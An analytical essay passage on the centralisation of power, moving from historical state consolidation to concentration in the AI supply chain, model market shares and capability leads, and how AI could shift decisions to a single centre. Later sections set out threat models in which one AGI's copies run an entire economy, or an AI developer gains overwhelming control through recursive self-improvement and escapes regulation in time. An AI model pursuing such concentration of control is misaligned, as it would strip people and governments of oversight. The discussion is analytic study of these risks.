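| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered the other states |
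| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China led a group of states that stayed separate |

By this rough summary, one power came to dominate every system except that of Greece and Persia. Kaufman and colleagues write that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They attribute this largely to the problem in the four-rivals example, where each state leaves the fighting to others. States also couldn't be sure which power was the greatest threat, and an alliance against the old leader sometimes helped a new one to rise. At home, people who would lose from reforms resisted them. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and likewise concluded that a balance of power isn't the natural condition of international politics.

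The result is strong evidence that rivals can't be relied on to stop a leader, but weaker evidence that states merge into one. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, and define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy. Korea and Vietnam recognised the Chinese emperor's superiority but had their own kings, armies and taxes. Such a system has a central node, but most of the other states in it still govern themselves.

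The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, just as the concentration of hardware stores depended on whether the market was a city or a country. Rome dominated the Mediterranean, but a system that also included its eastern neighbour, the Parthian empire, had two great powers. The dominant states also didn't last. Assyria fell within a few decades of its greatest extent, and the Maurya empire lasted less than 150 years.

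Outsiders often kept a system of states from uniting. In Europe, Russia and later the United States joined the system as new opponents for whichever state was strongest. A system that covers the whole world has no outsiders, so dominating it would be easier in that respect than dominating Europe was, although the conqueror would have far more territory to hold.

### From bands to a world state?

Bostrom extrapolates from a longer history. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have now added regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it leads to a single world order, or singleton. Bostrom cites the journalist Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) for this trend. Unlike Elias, Wright explains it mainly by gains from cooperation. New technologies bring more people into contact, who then find more ways to benefit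 from working together and create larger institutions to do so.

The last items in Bostrom's list, though, have less control over their members than the earlier ones had. A chiefdom could stop a village it had absorbed from leaving, but Britain left the European Union in 2020, and the United Nations can't tax its members. These organisations are evidence that states cooperate more than they used to, which supports Wright, but not that states are merging.

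Others have tried to calculate when the trend would end. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages. He fitted a curve to the decline in their number and extended it to a single world state in about AD 2300. The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured how much territory the largest states had held since about 3000 BC and projected a date more than a thousand years later than Carneiro's.

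Much of the difference between projected dates comes from the shape of the curve. If the number of political units fell by a steady percentage from Carneiro's 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 states today, it halved about every 260 years. At that rate, the last two states would merge around AD 4000. Carneiro got a much earlier date because his curve falls faster and faster. The date also depends on the starting figure, which is uncertain because nobody counted villages in 1000 BC. If there were only 100,000 units then, a steady percentage decline would end around AD 4600.

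In recent history, states have multiplied rather than consolidated. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the new members, such as Switzerland, were old states that joined late, but more than 80 were former colonies, and others came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Kaufman and colleagues say the colonial empires ended partly because nationalism made people harder to rule from abroad, and partly because more governments came to accept that nations had a right to govern themselves.

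The largest states haven't kept growing either. The British Empire covered nearly a quarter of the world's land around 1920. Russia, now the largest state, has about half as much territory as that empire did, and less than the Mongols held in the thirteenth century. China had about a third of the world's people in 1800, while India, now the most populous state, has about 18 per cent. If we treat each state's population as its market share, the HHI is about 700, which is equivalent to around 14 equal states and below the level American merger authorities would consider concentrated.

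The period since 1945 doesn't rule out a world state, because eighty years is a short part of a trend that has lasted several thousand, and empires have broken up before without stopping it. But anyone who uses the trend to forecast a world state has to explain why the number of states should start falling again.

### Why larger states need not become one

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore have modelled the size of states as a trade-off. A larger state can spread the cost of its army and courts over more taxpayers, but it has to govern people who live farther from the capital and disagree more about what the government should do.

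Suppose a state's fixed costs are £10 billion a year, and each additional million people makes government worse by an amount worth £1 to every citizen. For a state of s million people, the cost per citizen in pounds is

10,000 / s + s

This is lowest at 100 million people, where each of the two costs is £100. If better communications halved the second cost, the best size would rise to about 141 million. Further improvements could make states grow for centuries. But the best size would reach 8,000 million, roughly everyone alive, only after the second cost had fallen by a factor of 6,400. Predicting a single state from the upward trend assumes that the cost will keep falling that far.

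The best size for a state can also shrink. A small country that can trade freely doesn't need a large home market, and one that doesn't expect an invasion needs less of an army. Both conditions became more common after 1945, which may help explain why so many small states survived.

The last merger, which would unite the whole world, would also lack the outside enemy that helped to bring about many earlier ones. The American colonies united against Britain, and the German states joined Prussia in a war against France. Bostrom suggests that a shared danger, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, could have the same effect. A state that tried to complete the process by force would now face opponents with nuclear weapons.

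### Conquest and custom

Conquest is deliberate, since someone orders the attack, knows its target and usually wants the territory. The monopoly that results from many conquests may still be unplanned, if each ruler wanted only one more province or a safer frontier. Most political consolidation therefore falls between the ordinary commercial case and planned dominance, as in Qin's final campaigns.

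This makes states a poor model for hubs that form through customers' choices. The 200 banks chose to open accounts with one intermediary, but the people of Qi had no say in joining Qin. A bank that prefers another supplier can also keep it in business, which a village usually couldn't do for its old ruler. Nozick's theory is a closer analogy, but its clients also move because one agency has beaten another in a fight.

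Conquest also concentrates power faster than competition for customers. A conqueror takes the rival's land, taxes and soldiers, and the rival disappears, whereas a company that loses a customer keeps its factories and can try again. The closest equivalent in business is a takeover, which is how Standard Oil gained much of its share. But a government can block a takeover or break up the company afterwards, and Qin had no government above it. Elias pointed out that companies compete without violence only because a state already has a monopoly of force.

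The analogy between states and companies holds better for fear as a motive. Elias thought that merchants expand partly because they fear that competitors will outgrow them and drive them out of business, just as states expand because they fear their neighbours. A company content with its size may buy a rival mainly to keep someone else from buying it. If several companies think this way, the market can lose most of its competitors even though each buyer would have preferred to leave things as they were.

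## How concentrated is AI, and is one actor pulling ahead?

AI companies seem to share this fear of being outgrown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times what it spent in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Much of the money spent on computing goes to data centre owners, who pay chip companies, which pay factories and the makers of factory equipment. A company could therefore become central to AI either by making the best models or by controlling something that every model needs.

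### From minerals to models

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Smelters turn quartz into silicon, and refineries recover gallium, a metal used in some chips, while processing aluminium ore. Copper, graphite and rare earths go into the equipment that generates, stores and carries electricity.

Engineers design chips with specialised software, and factories print the designs onto discs of silicon. For the most advanced chips, factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns with light of a very short wavelength. An AI accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of calculations at once. It needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply it with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the accelerator and its memory into a working unit.

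Data centres run thousands of these units, and cloud companies rent them out. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use them to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are good. They then need more computing power to run the model for customers.

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for most of these steps, with data as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
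|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading models | Largest developer, 19% | About 1,150 |

Model usage is about as concentrated as a market with 8.7 equal-sized developers, and high-bandwidth memory is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal-sized firms. There is no concentration index for accelerators, but one company supplies about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 7,400.

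The problem with electricity is the queue for grid connections rather than a dominant seller, so it doesn't fit on this scale. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Longer waits give a greater advantage to companies that already have power.

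Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms or countries that the sources name, so each index is a minimum. This hardly matters for packaging, where even a single rival with the remaining 10 per cent would add only 100 to the 8,100. The figures also measure different things, which is a larger problem. Gallium is measured by country, so the index treats all Chinese producers as one, which makes sense only because their government can restrict all their exports. The cloud figure uses revenue instead of computing capacity, and the model figure comes from one website on one day. These differences are too small to explain the gap between 1,150 and 8,100, but they make the gap between models and cloud computing meaningless.

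### Chokepoints with different holders

Different companies and countries control the most concentrated steps in the supply chain. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Two of the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. Nvidia, which designs most accelerators, is American, as are the three largest cloud companies. China produces the gallium. TSMC can't make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, but ASML has few other customers for them. Several of these companies and countries could therefore halt much of the chain, though they would do themselves great harm, and none could run it alone.

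Counting links can miss these chokepoints. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the relationships between AI organisations. Google had the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163) and Microsoft (1,031). ASML wasn't among the top 15, partly because the search started from 36 model developers, which included Google, Nvidia and Microsoft but not ASML or TSMC. A firm can also be indispensable with very few customers, like the clearing house between two groups of banks. When Cen and colleagues instead ranked suppliers by how far up the chain they were, TSMC came first.

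How much power a chokepoint gives also depends on how long it would take to replace. If gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.9 per cent. Chipmakers could easily pay that, so the main danger is being unable to buy gallium at all. But gallium isn't scarce. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the material from which aluminium is made, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced. China's hold on gallium might therefore last only as long as it takes to build recovery plants, whereas ASML's machines would be much harder to copy.

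Gallium is also an example of emergent centralisation. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Each decision made commercial sense, but together they left China with nearly the whole market. China's role was more deliberate, since it had invested heavily in refining for two decades. Geology explains little of China's dominance in refining. For example, China also refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, though it has only 1.3 per cent of the reserves.

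### Why neighbouring hubs might merge

Monopolists at successive steps of a supply chain have a reason to merge. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units of computing at a price of p per unit, and production costs nothing. A single company controlling both chips and data centres would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36. If the two are separate, the chip monopolist does best by charging 6 per unit, and the data-centre monopolist then adds its own margin and charges customers 9. Customers buy only 3 units, so the chip monopolist earns 18 and the data-centre monopolist 9, or 27 in total. A merger would raise their joint profit by a third and cut the price from 9 to 6, so customers might welcome it too.

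Companies have been moving into neighbouring steps for some time. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, Amazon and Microsoft have also developed chips, and Nvidia offers models. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Google's chips make Nvidia easier to avoid, but they also make Google more important in two layers. TSMC faces little new competition as a result, because it manufactures chips for both companies.

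Exclusive contracts can have effects similar to those of a merger. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and was developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI required investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

Neither arrangement kept the market closed. According to reports collected by Cen and colleagues, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was no longer exclusive in April 2026, and OpenAI now also offers its models through Google's cloud. Nvidia invested in xAI, one of OpenAI's rivals, in January 2026. But OpenAI committed in 2025 to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so it still depends heavily on Microsoft even though it is free to use other suppliers.

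### What governments do on purpose

Governments are trying to change who holds these hubs, so some of the concentration in AI, and some of any future dispersal, is planned. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research. The European Chips Act of 2023 allocated €43 billion, and Korinek and Vipra put China's latest chip fund at $47.5 billion.

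Subsidies can spread production across countries without spreading it across companies. A TSMC factory in Arizona reduces Taiwan's share of chipmaking but not TSMC's. The factory would help chip buyers if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, but not if TSMC raised its prices.

Governments use export controls to turn the hubs into chokepoints. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has prevented ASML from selling EUV machines there. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia was allowed to sell it a more powerful type. China required licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. It suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of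 a trade truce, which is some evidence that each side could hurt the other enough to make it bargain.

Controls also give the target a reason to build a substitute, as sanctions did in finance. China responded to the American restrictions by expanding its own production of chips and chipmaking equipment. Akimitsu reports that after China imposed controls on gallium, companies announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Ordinary buyers would probably never have paid for these projects, because Chinese gallium was cheaper. China's deliberate use of its position may therefore make the gallium market less concentrated, though no one had planned the concentration.

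### Usage, revenue and computing power

Concentration among model developers depends on what we count. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models in one place. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more than most users do. The figure also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from a developer.

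Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, and American developers accounted for 33 per cent. Treating each country as one supplier gives an HHI of 66² + 33², or about 5,400, almost five times the figure for companies. The United States leads in revenue, however. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

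If those eight companies were the whole market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 91 per cent of it, and the HHI would be at least 4,100. This overstates concentration, because Google and others also sell AI. The contrast with OpenRouter makes sense, because the developer of a cheap model can be a hub for usage without earning much from it.

Akimitsu also reports an index of only about 490 for 2025, based on how many leading models each organisation produced. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models counted that year, and American ones 68. The count gives a model with no users the same weight as one with a hundred million, so it is a better measure of who can build models than of who is central.

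Spending on computing may be a better guide to future strength. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up in about two and a half years even if OpenAI were now spending twice as much. But Anthropic's annual spending would by then have risen from about $40 billion to more than $1 trillion, so these growth rates are unlikely to last that long.

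Cen and colleagues conclude from their map of relationships between companies that the AI industry is becoming more concentrated. The most connected 10 per cent of companies have 80 per cent of all relationships, a share that has tended to rise. But the HHI, another measure of concentration, has tended to fall, and is now at the level it would have if the network were made up of about 51 equal firms. Both can happen if many small firms join the network while the links at the top spread over more large ones. The leading companies mostly belong to different clusters of partners. For example, OpenAI is grouped with Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic with Amazon. This looks more like a growing core with several hubs than one company pulling away, but the map relies on press reports of deals, which are only a rough measure of how much firms depend on each other.

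### The case for a single winner

Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency towards concentration in this market. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its competitors, and at the end of 2023 products based on OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Korinek and Vipra later softened the conclusion but kept most of the reasons for it.

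AI is concentrated mainly because of the fixed cost of training. By one estimate, the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and spending on leading models had been roughly tripling every year. Running a finished model for another customer is cheap by comparison, so economies of scale are large. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a developer that enters a new line of business doesn't have to start again.

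The number of developers that can compete depends on whether costs grow faster than the market. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year above the cost of running their models, and each must spend $6 billion a year to keep its model competitive. The market can then support ten developers. If earnings double every year and the required spending triples, it can support six the next year, then four, then two and then one. If both triple, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

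Data and skilled staff add to the advantage of established firms. Google and Meta can train models on material from their own platforms, while outsiders increasingly have to get permission or pay. One survey found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace scarce data with model-generated text, but this requires more computing power, which favours large companies. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

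Customers can also strengthen a leader. The developer can use their conversations to improve its model, and a better model attracts more customers. Many people also stay with the first assistant they try. Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster than its competitors can.

Some fear that the AI market could repeat the history of online platforms, where many companies lost money for years in the hope of being the one that survived. In that case, today's fierce competition could still end in monopoly.

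### Why the market hasn't tipped

The feedback was weaker than OpenAI's early lead suggested. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. OpenAI's best model beat Google's only about 55 per cent of the time, and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58 per cent. xAI, now part of SpaceX, ranked third only 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. Apparently, anyone with enough money could build a competitive model, though few people have as much money as Musk.

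Foundation models also have weak network effects, since a person gains little from ChatGPT when a neighbour starts using it. Data from users helps improve models to some extent, but it isn't the main source of improvement. If a developer learns much more from its first million conversations than from the next million, a smaller rival can catch up.

Competition has sharply lowered prices. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Low prices are good for customers, but they strengthen the argument about fixed costs, because a developer that earns almost nothing above its running costs can't pay for its next model without outside money. If investors lose patience, only the richest companies may be left.

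Open-weight models limit what the leader can charge. Because any cloud company can run them, competition keeps their price close to the cost of computing power. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The leader can therefore charge a high price mainly for work that the best models of four months ago couldn't do. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where open-weight models trail by six or seven months in tests of hacking and other skills.

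This check depends on companies continuing to give their models away. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had started late and earned its money from advertising. A company in that position loses little by making its rivals' product cheaper, but it might stop if it took the lead or if development became too expensive. Llama's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, to keep other social networks from benefiting. Open-weight models don't reduce dependence on chips, because whoever runs them needs the same kind of hardware.

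Many business customers can easily use several providers' models at once (multi-homing), because they pay for the amount they use and can send each task to a different model. IBM, for example, develops its own models but rents OpenAI's when a client needs a larger one. Individuals usually pay a flat monthly fee, so a second assistant costs them the same whether they use it occasionally or daily. Switching also becomes harder once a company has built its procedures around one model or stored years of work with one provider. The ease of switching on OpenRouter is therefore poor evidence that a hospital or bank could change models in a week.

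### The lead at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Between September 2024 and mid-2026, the top score rose by about 14 points a year, so a 14-point gap corresponds to a delay of roughly one year. The following table uses Epoch AI's scores for models released by 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
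| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

Eight developers, three of them Chinese, were within about seven and a half months of each other in capability. In the model where newcomers prefer fitter nodes, one hub can dominate only when good competitors are scarce, and they weren't scarce here. Google ranked only fifth in capability although it had the most links on Cen and colleagues' map, so a developer's capability and its position in the network can differ a great deal.

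By these scores, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. Globaia, a website that uses the same index, counts 12 changes by the time the record score reached 174. The exact number is uncertain because many of the differences between scores are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores themselves. For example, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, while the plausible range for each score was about six points wide.

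The number of lead changes also makes the race look more even than it was. The lead changed hands five times from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, but OpenAI held it for 596 of the 635 days. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days. This fits Korinek and Vipra's observation that OpenAI repeatedly released an improved model soon after losing first place. OpenAI led for most of this period but did not leave the others behind.

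Anthropic and OpenAI may be pulling away from other AI developers, but the two were still close in November 2026. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate of progress, that was a lead of about four months. Just over a week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

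A lead of a few months could still matter if customers signed long contracts during it, or if it let a company improve its next model faster. The index covers only models that Epoch has been able to score, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than the index shows.

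## Could AI itself move decisions and resources towards a centre?

AI could also change how much a single organisation can run. The best-known argument that nobody can run a whole economy comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could ever have enough, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns passing local circumstances, such as a lorry about to make a half-empty journey. The people on the spot often can't put what they know into words, and their reports would soon be out of date.

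Markets get round this problem with prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know about the mine.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot in two ways. It turns knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data that a head office can own and copy. It also lets the head office process far more of that data. By one estimate they cite, conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second.

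### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. The three first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to make, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify this effort. Finally, they divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can still run it if talks with headquarters break down, so she gets a better deal and has more reason to make an effort.

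The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can't do business with each other without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she contributes only what she could produce alone. In a sixth of the orders, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in a third she joins last.

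Who should own the cafés then depends on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of a manager's productivity that she would keep if she worked without headquarters.

For example, say an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth £60 in partnership with headquarters, and α is 0.2, so the hour is worth £12 if she works alone. If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of £60 and half of £12, or £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but the hour is worth λ × £60 in partnership, and her sixth is λ × £10. What she gets for joining last is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work if λ is above 1.6. The general condition is

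λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so centralisation can be more efficient even when the coordination gain is below this threshold.

The result reverses if, as Hayek assumed, knowledge can't move. The second café's ovens are useless to headquarters without the second manager's knowledge, so owning them adds nothing to headquarters' partnership with the first manager. She would get £10 for her hour under central ownership and £16 as an owner. In this model, AI favours centralisation by letting headquarters own the managers' knowledge as well as their ovens.

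### How much headquarters can handle

A headquarters might own all the relevant knowledge and still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. If all the managers are alike, centralisation is more efficient when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 units and local autonomy of 0.2, the second factor is about 1.2, and the threshold depends on how many units headquarters can handle.

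| Units headquarters can handle | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 75 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

With a capacity of 25 units, central direction is worthwhile only if it makes effort almost five times as productive, but with a capacity of 100, an improvement of just over 20 per cent is enough.

The fall is this steep partly because the comparison assumes that headquarters owns either every unit or none. By the same formulas, a headquarters that bought just the 25 units it could handle would need a coordination gain of only about 1.2 on those units. Limited capacity may therefore lead to several medium-sized firms instead of 100 independent managers, and AI that raised this capacity could lead those firms to merge.

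### Evidence from shops

Retailers were moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Arkansas, where managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Other research they cite found that firms investing heavily in information technology grew, mainly in sales rather than staff.

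This fits the model, but chains also grew because they could buy goods more cheaply, which has little to do with who knows the customers. As the hardware-store example showed, the spread of chains can also give each town more choice. There was little evidence about AI itself when Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote. They describe a trial in which Anthropic let an AI model run a small shop. The model made some absurd choices, and the shop didn't make a profit. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of what they could do now.

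Some forces work against centralisation. People still do better than AI in some rare situations, which leave little data to learn from, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to shrink this advantage over time. A local decision-maker can react before a signal reaches a distant one. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would be as good. Knowledge held at headquarters can also spread outwards. If an independent café can rent forecasting software as good as a chain's, its owner has less reason to sell.

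### From one firm to the whole world

Central control could be more efficient inside firms without giving the world a single centre. The model begins with one headquarters, so it can't show that one headquarters would absorb its rivals. If ten equal companies each moved every decision to head office, their market would be no more concentrated than before, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 1,000.

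The parties in the model also agree on whichever arrangement produces the most in total. Governments and rival companies often can't make such a bargain, because whoever gives up control has no guarantee of getting a fair share later. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the coordination gain is the same whichever units are combined, an assumption they call quite strong. A café has more to coordinate with another café, such as suppliers and recipes, than with a telephone network.

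Ludwig von Mises had raised another difficulty in 1920. If factories and machines weren't privately owned, he argued, they would have no market prices, and a planner couldn't tell whether it was using them well. A carmaker that produces its own steel can compare its costs with the price of steel from other companies. A single owner of every steelworks would have no outside price to compare with. AI might estimate such prices, but without the competing offers that produce them today.

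### Copies of one AI

Large firms also have trouble because their employees have their own aims. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and the firm pays people to check on other people. Economists call these agency problems. Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, could remove most of these problems. Copies of one AGI that all shared the chief executive's aims could ask each other for the truth. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2014.

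If each worker adds £100,000 a year but every pair of workers costs the firm £100 in friction, the firm stops growing at about 1,000 workers, because the thousandth forms 999 new pairs and so adds almost nothing overall. If copies of an AI reduce the friction to £1 per pair, the firm can grow to about 100,000 workers. The limit disappears only if the friction falls to zero.

Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AGI shouldn't control everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also suggests that some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI to out-compete countries that refused.

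Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument about agency problems compelling but questioned how far it went. At large companies, he had found the company's plan too large and complex to understand, which was a bigger problem than disagreeing with it. Copies with identical aims would still have to communicate. Dai replied that each division could operate like a separate company, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination would clearly help. Shah worried that these divisions might become monopolies in their fields, leaving no alternative even to an inefficient one. This resembles Mises's problem, since the owner would have no competitor to learn from. Shah came to accept that agency problems were significantly larger than the other costs, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

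They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected competition law to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful, and was more worried about governments that their people could no longer control. Dai answered that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, so countries would come under pressure to allow giant AI-run companies if those became more efficient. He conceded that voters who feared concentrated power would still resist, but said that countries that listened to them might fall behind.

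Shah then asked what would make a less efficient country disappear, since a bankrupt company closes but a poor country usually survives unless someone conquers it. Dai thought such countries would survive but lose influence. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake theirs, and admitted that this was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory.

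Shah's question matters because Dai's argument leads first to one centre per country. A single centre for the world would then take conquest, a voluntary union or an overwhelming economic lead. Dai's argument also assumes that developers can make copies that reliably share their owner's aims. Identical copies may also share faults, so an error could affect the whole organisation at once, much as Microsoft's outage affected its customers.

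### AI that improves AI

An overwhelming lead could come from AI doing AI research, the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described, in which the best model helps to build the next one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI's contribution rivals the human one. But these figures describe AI as a whole, so they are a reason to expect rapid progress, which several developers could share.

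Whether the feedback widens a lead depends on how quickly research gets harder. If a developer's AI does all its research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

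A rival with the same abilities starts 12 months later. In the accelerating case, the leader has completed six doublings by the time the rival completes its third, so the leader's software is eight times as efficient as the rival's. In the slowing case, the leader is less than a third of the way through its fourth doubling when the rival completes its third. The rival stays 12 months behind in both cases, but the leader's relative advantage in efficiency grows in the first and shrinks in the second.

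In the strongest version of this argument, the leader ends up controlling both AI and the rest of the economy. This version relies on at least five assumptions.

1. Research doesn't get harder too fast. In the example, each doubling must need less than twice as much work as the last. This is hard to measure in advance, and the answer could change as developers use up the easier improvements.
2. Ideas leak slowly. The four-month lag of open-weight models is a third of the first doubling in the accelerating case, but the fifth doubling takes less than four months. Rivals would have to copy faster as progress sped up, and a developer that kept its best model for internal use would make this harder.
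3. The leader has enough computing power. If experiments take up half of research time and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.
4. A lead in AI turns into control elsewhere. The leader would still need chips and electricity from other companies, as well as customers willing to depend on it.
5. Nobody stops the leader in time. Suppliers could refuse to sell to it, and governments could regulate it or take it over.

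Economists disagree about the third assumption. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, one economist points out that a standard growth model, named after the economist Charles Jones, sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden increase in AI researchers speeds up progress enormously. In other models, research depends only on spending on equipment, so automating the researchers has no effect on progress. He considers these other models too extreme and Jones's model closer to the truth, but thinks it can mislead too.

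The fifth assumption is more plausible if progress is very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. Faster technology doesn't make people think faster or parliaments meet more often. An AI developer's rivals may use AI to respond, but a court probably can't hear a case in an afternoon.

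Automated research can also concentrate decisions inside a company without giving it a lead over competitors. Employees who do essential work can object, resign or talk to journalists. A developer may replace them with AI just because AI is cheaper, leaving a handful of executives to make decisions that hundreds of people could once question. The developer could hire more people to supervise the AI, but a competitor that didn't would have lower costs.

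### When institutions stop needing people

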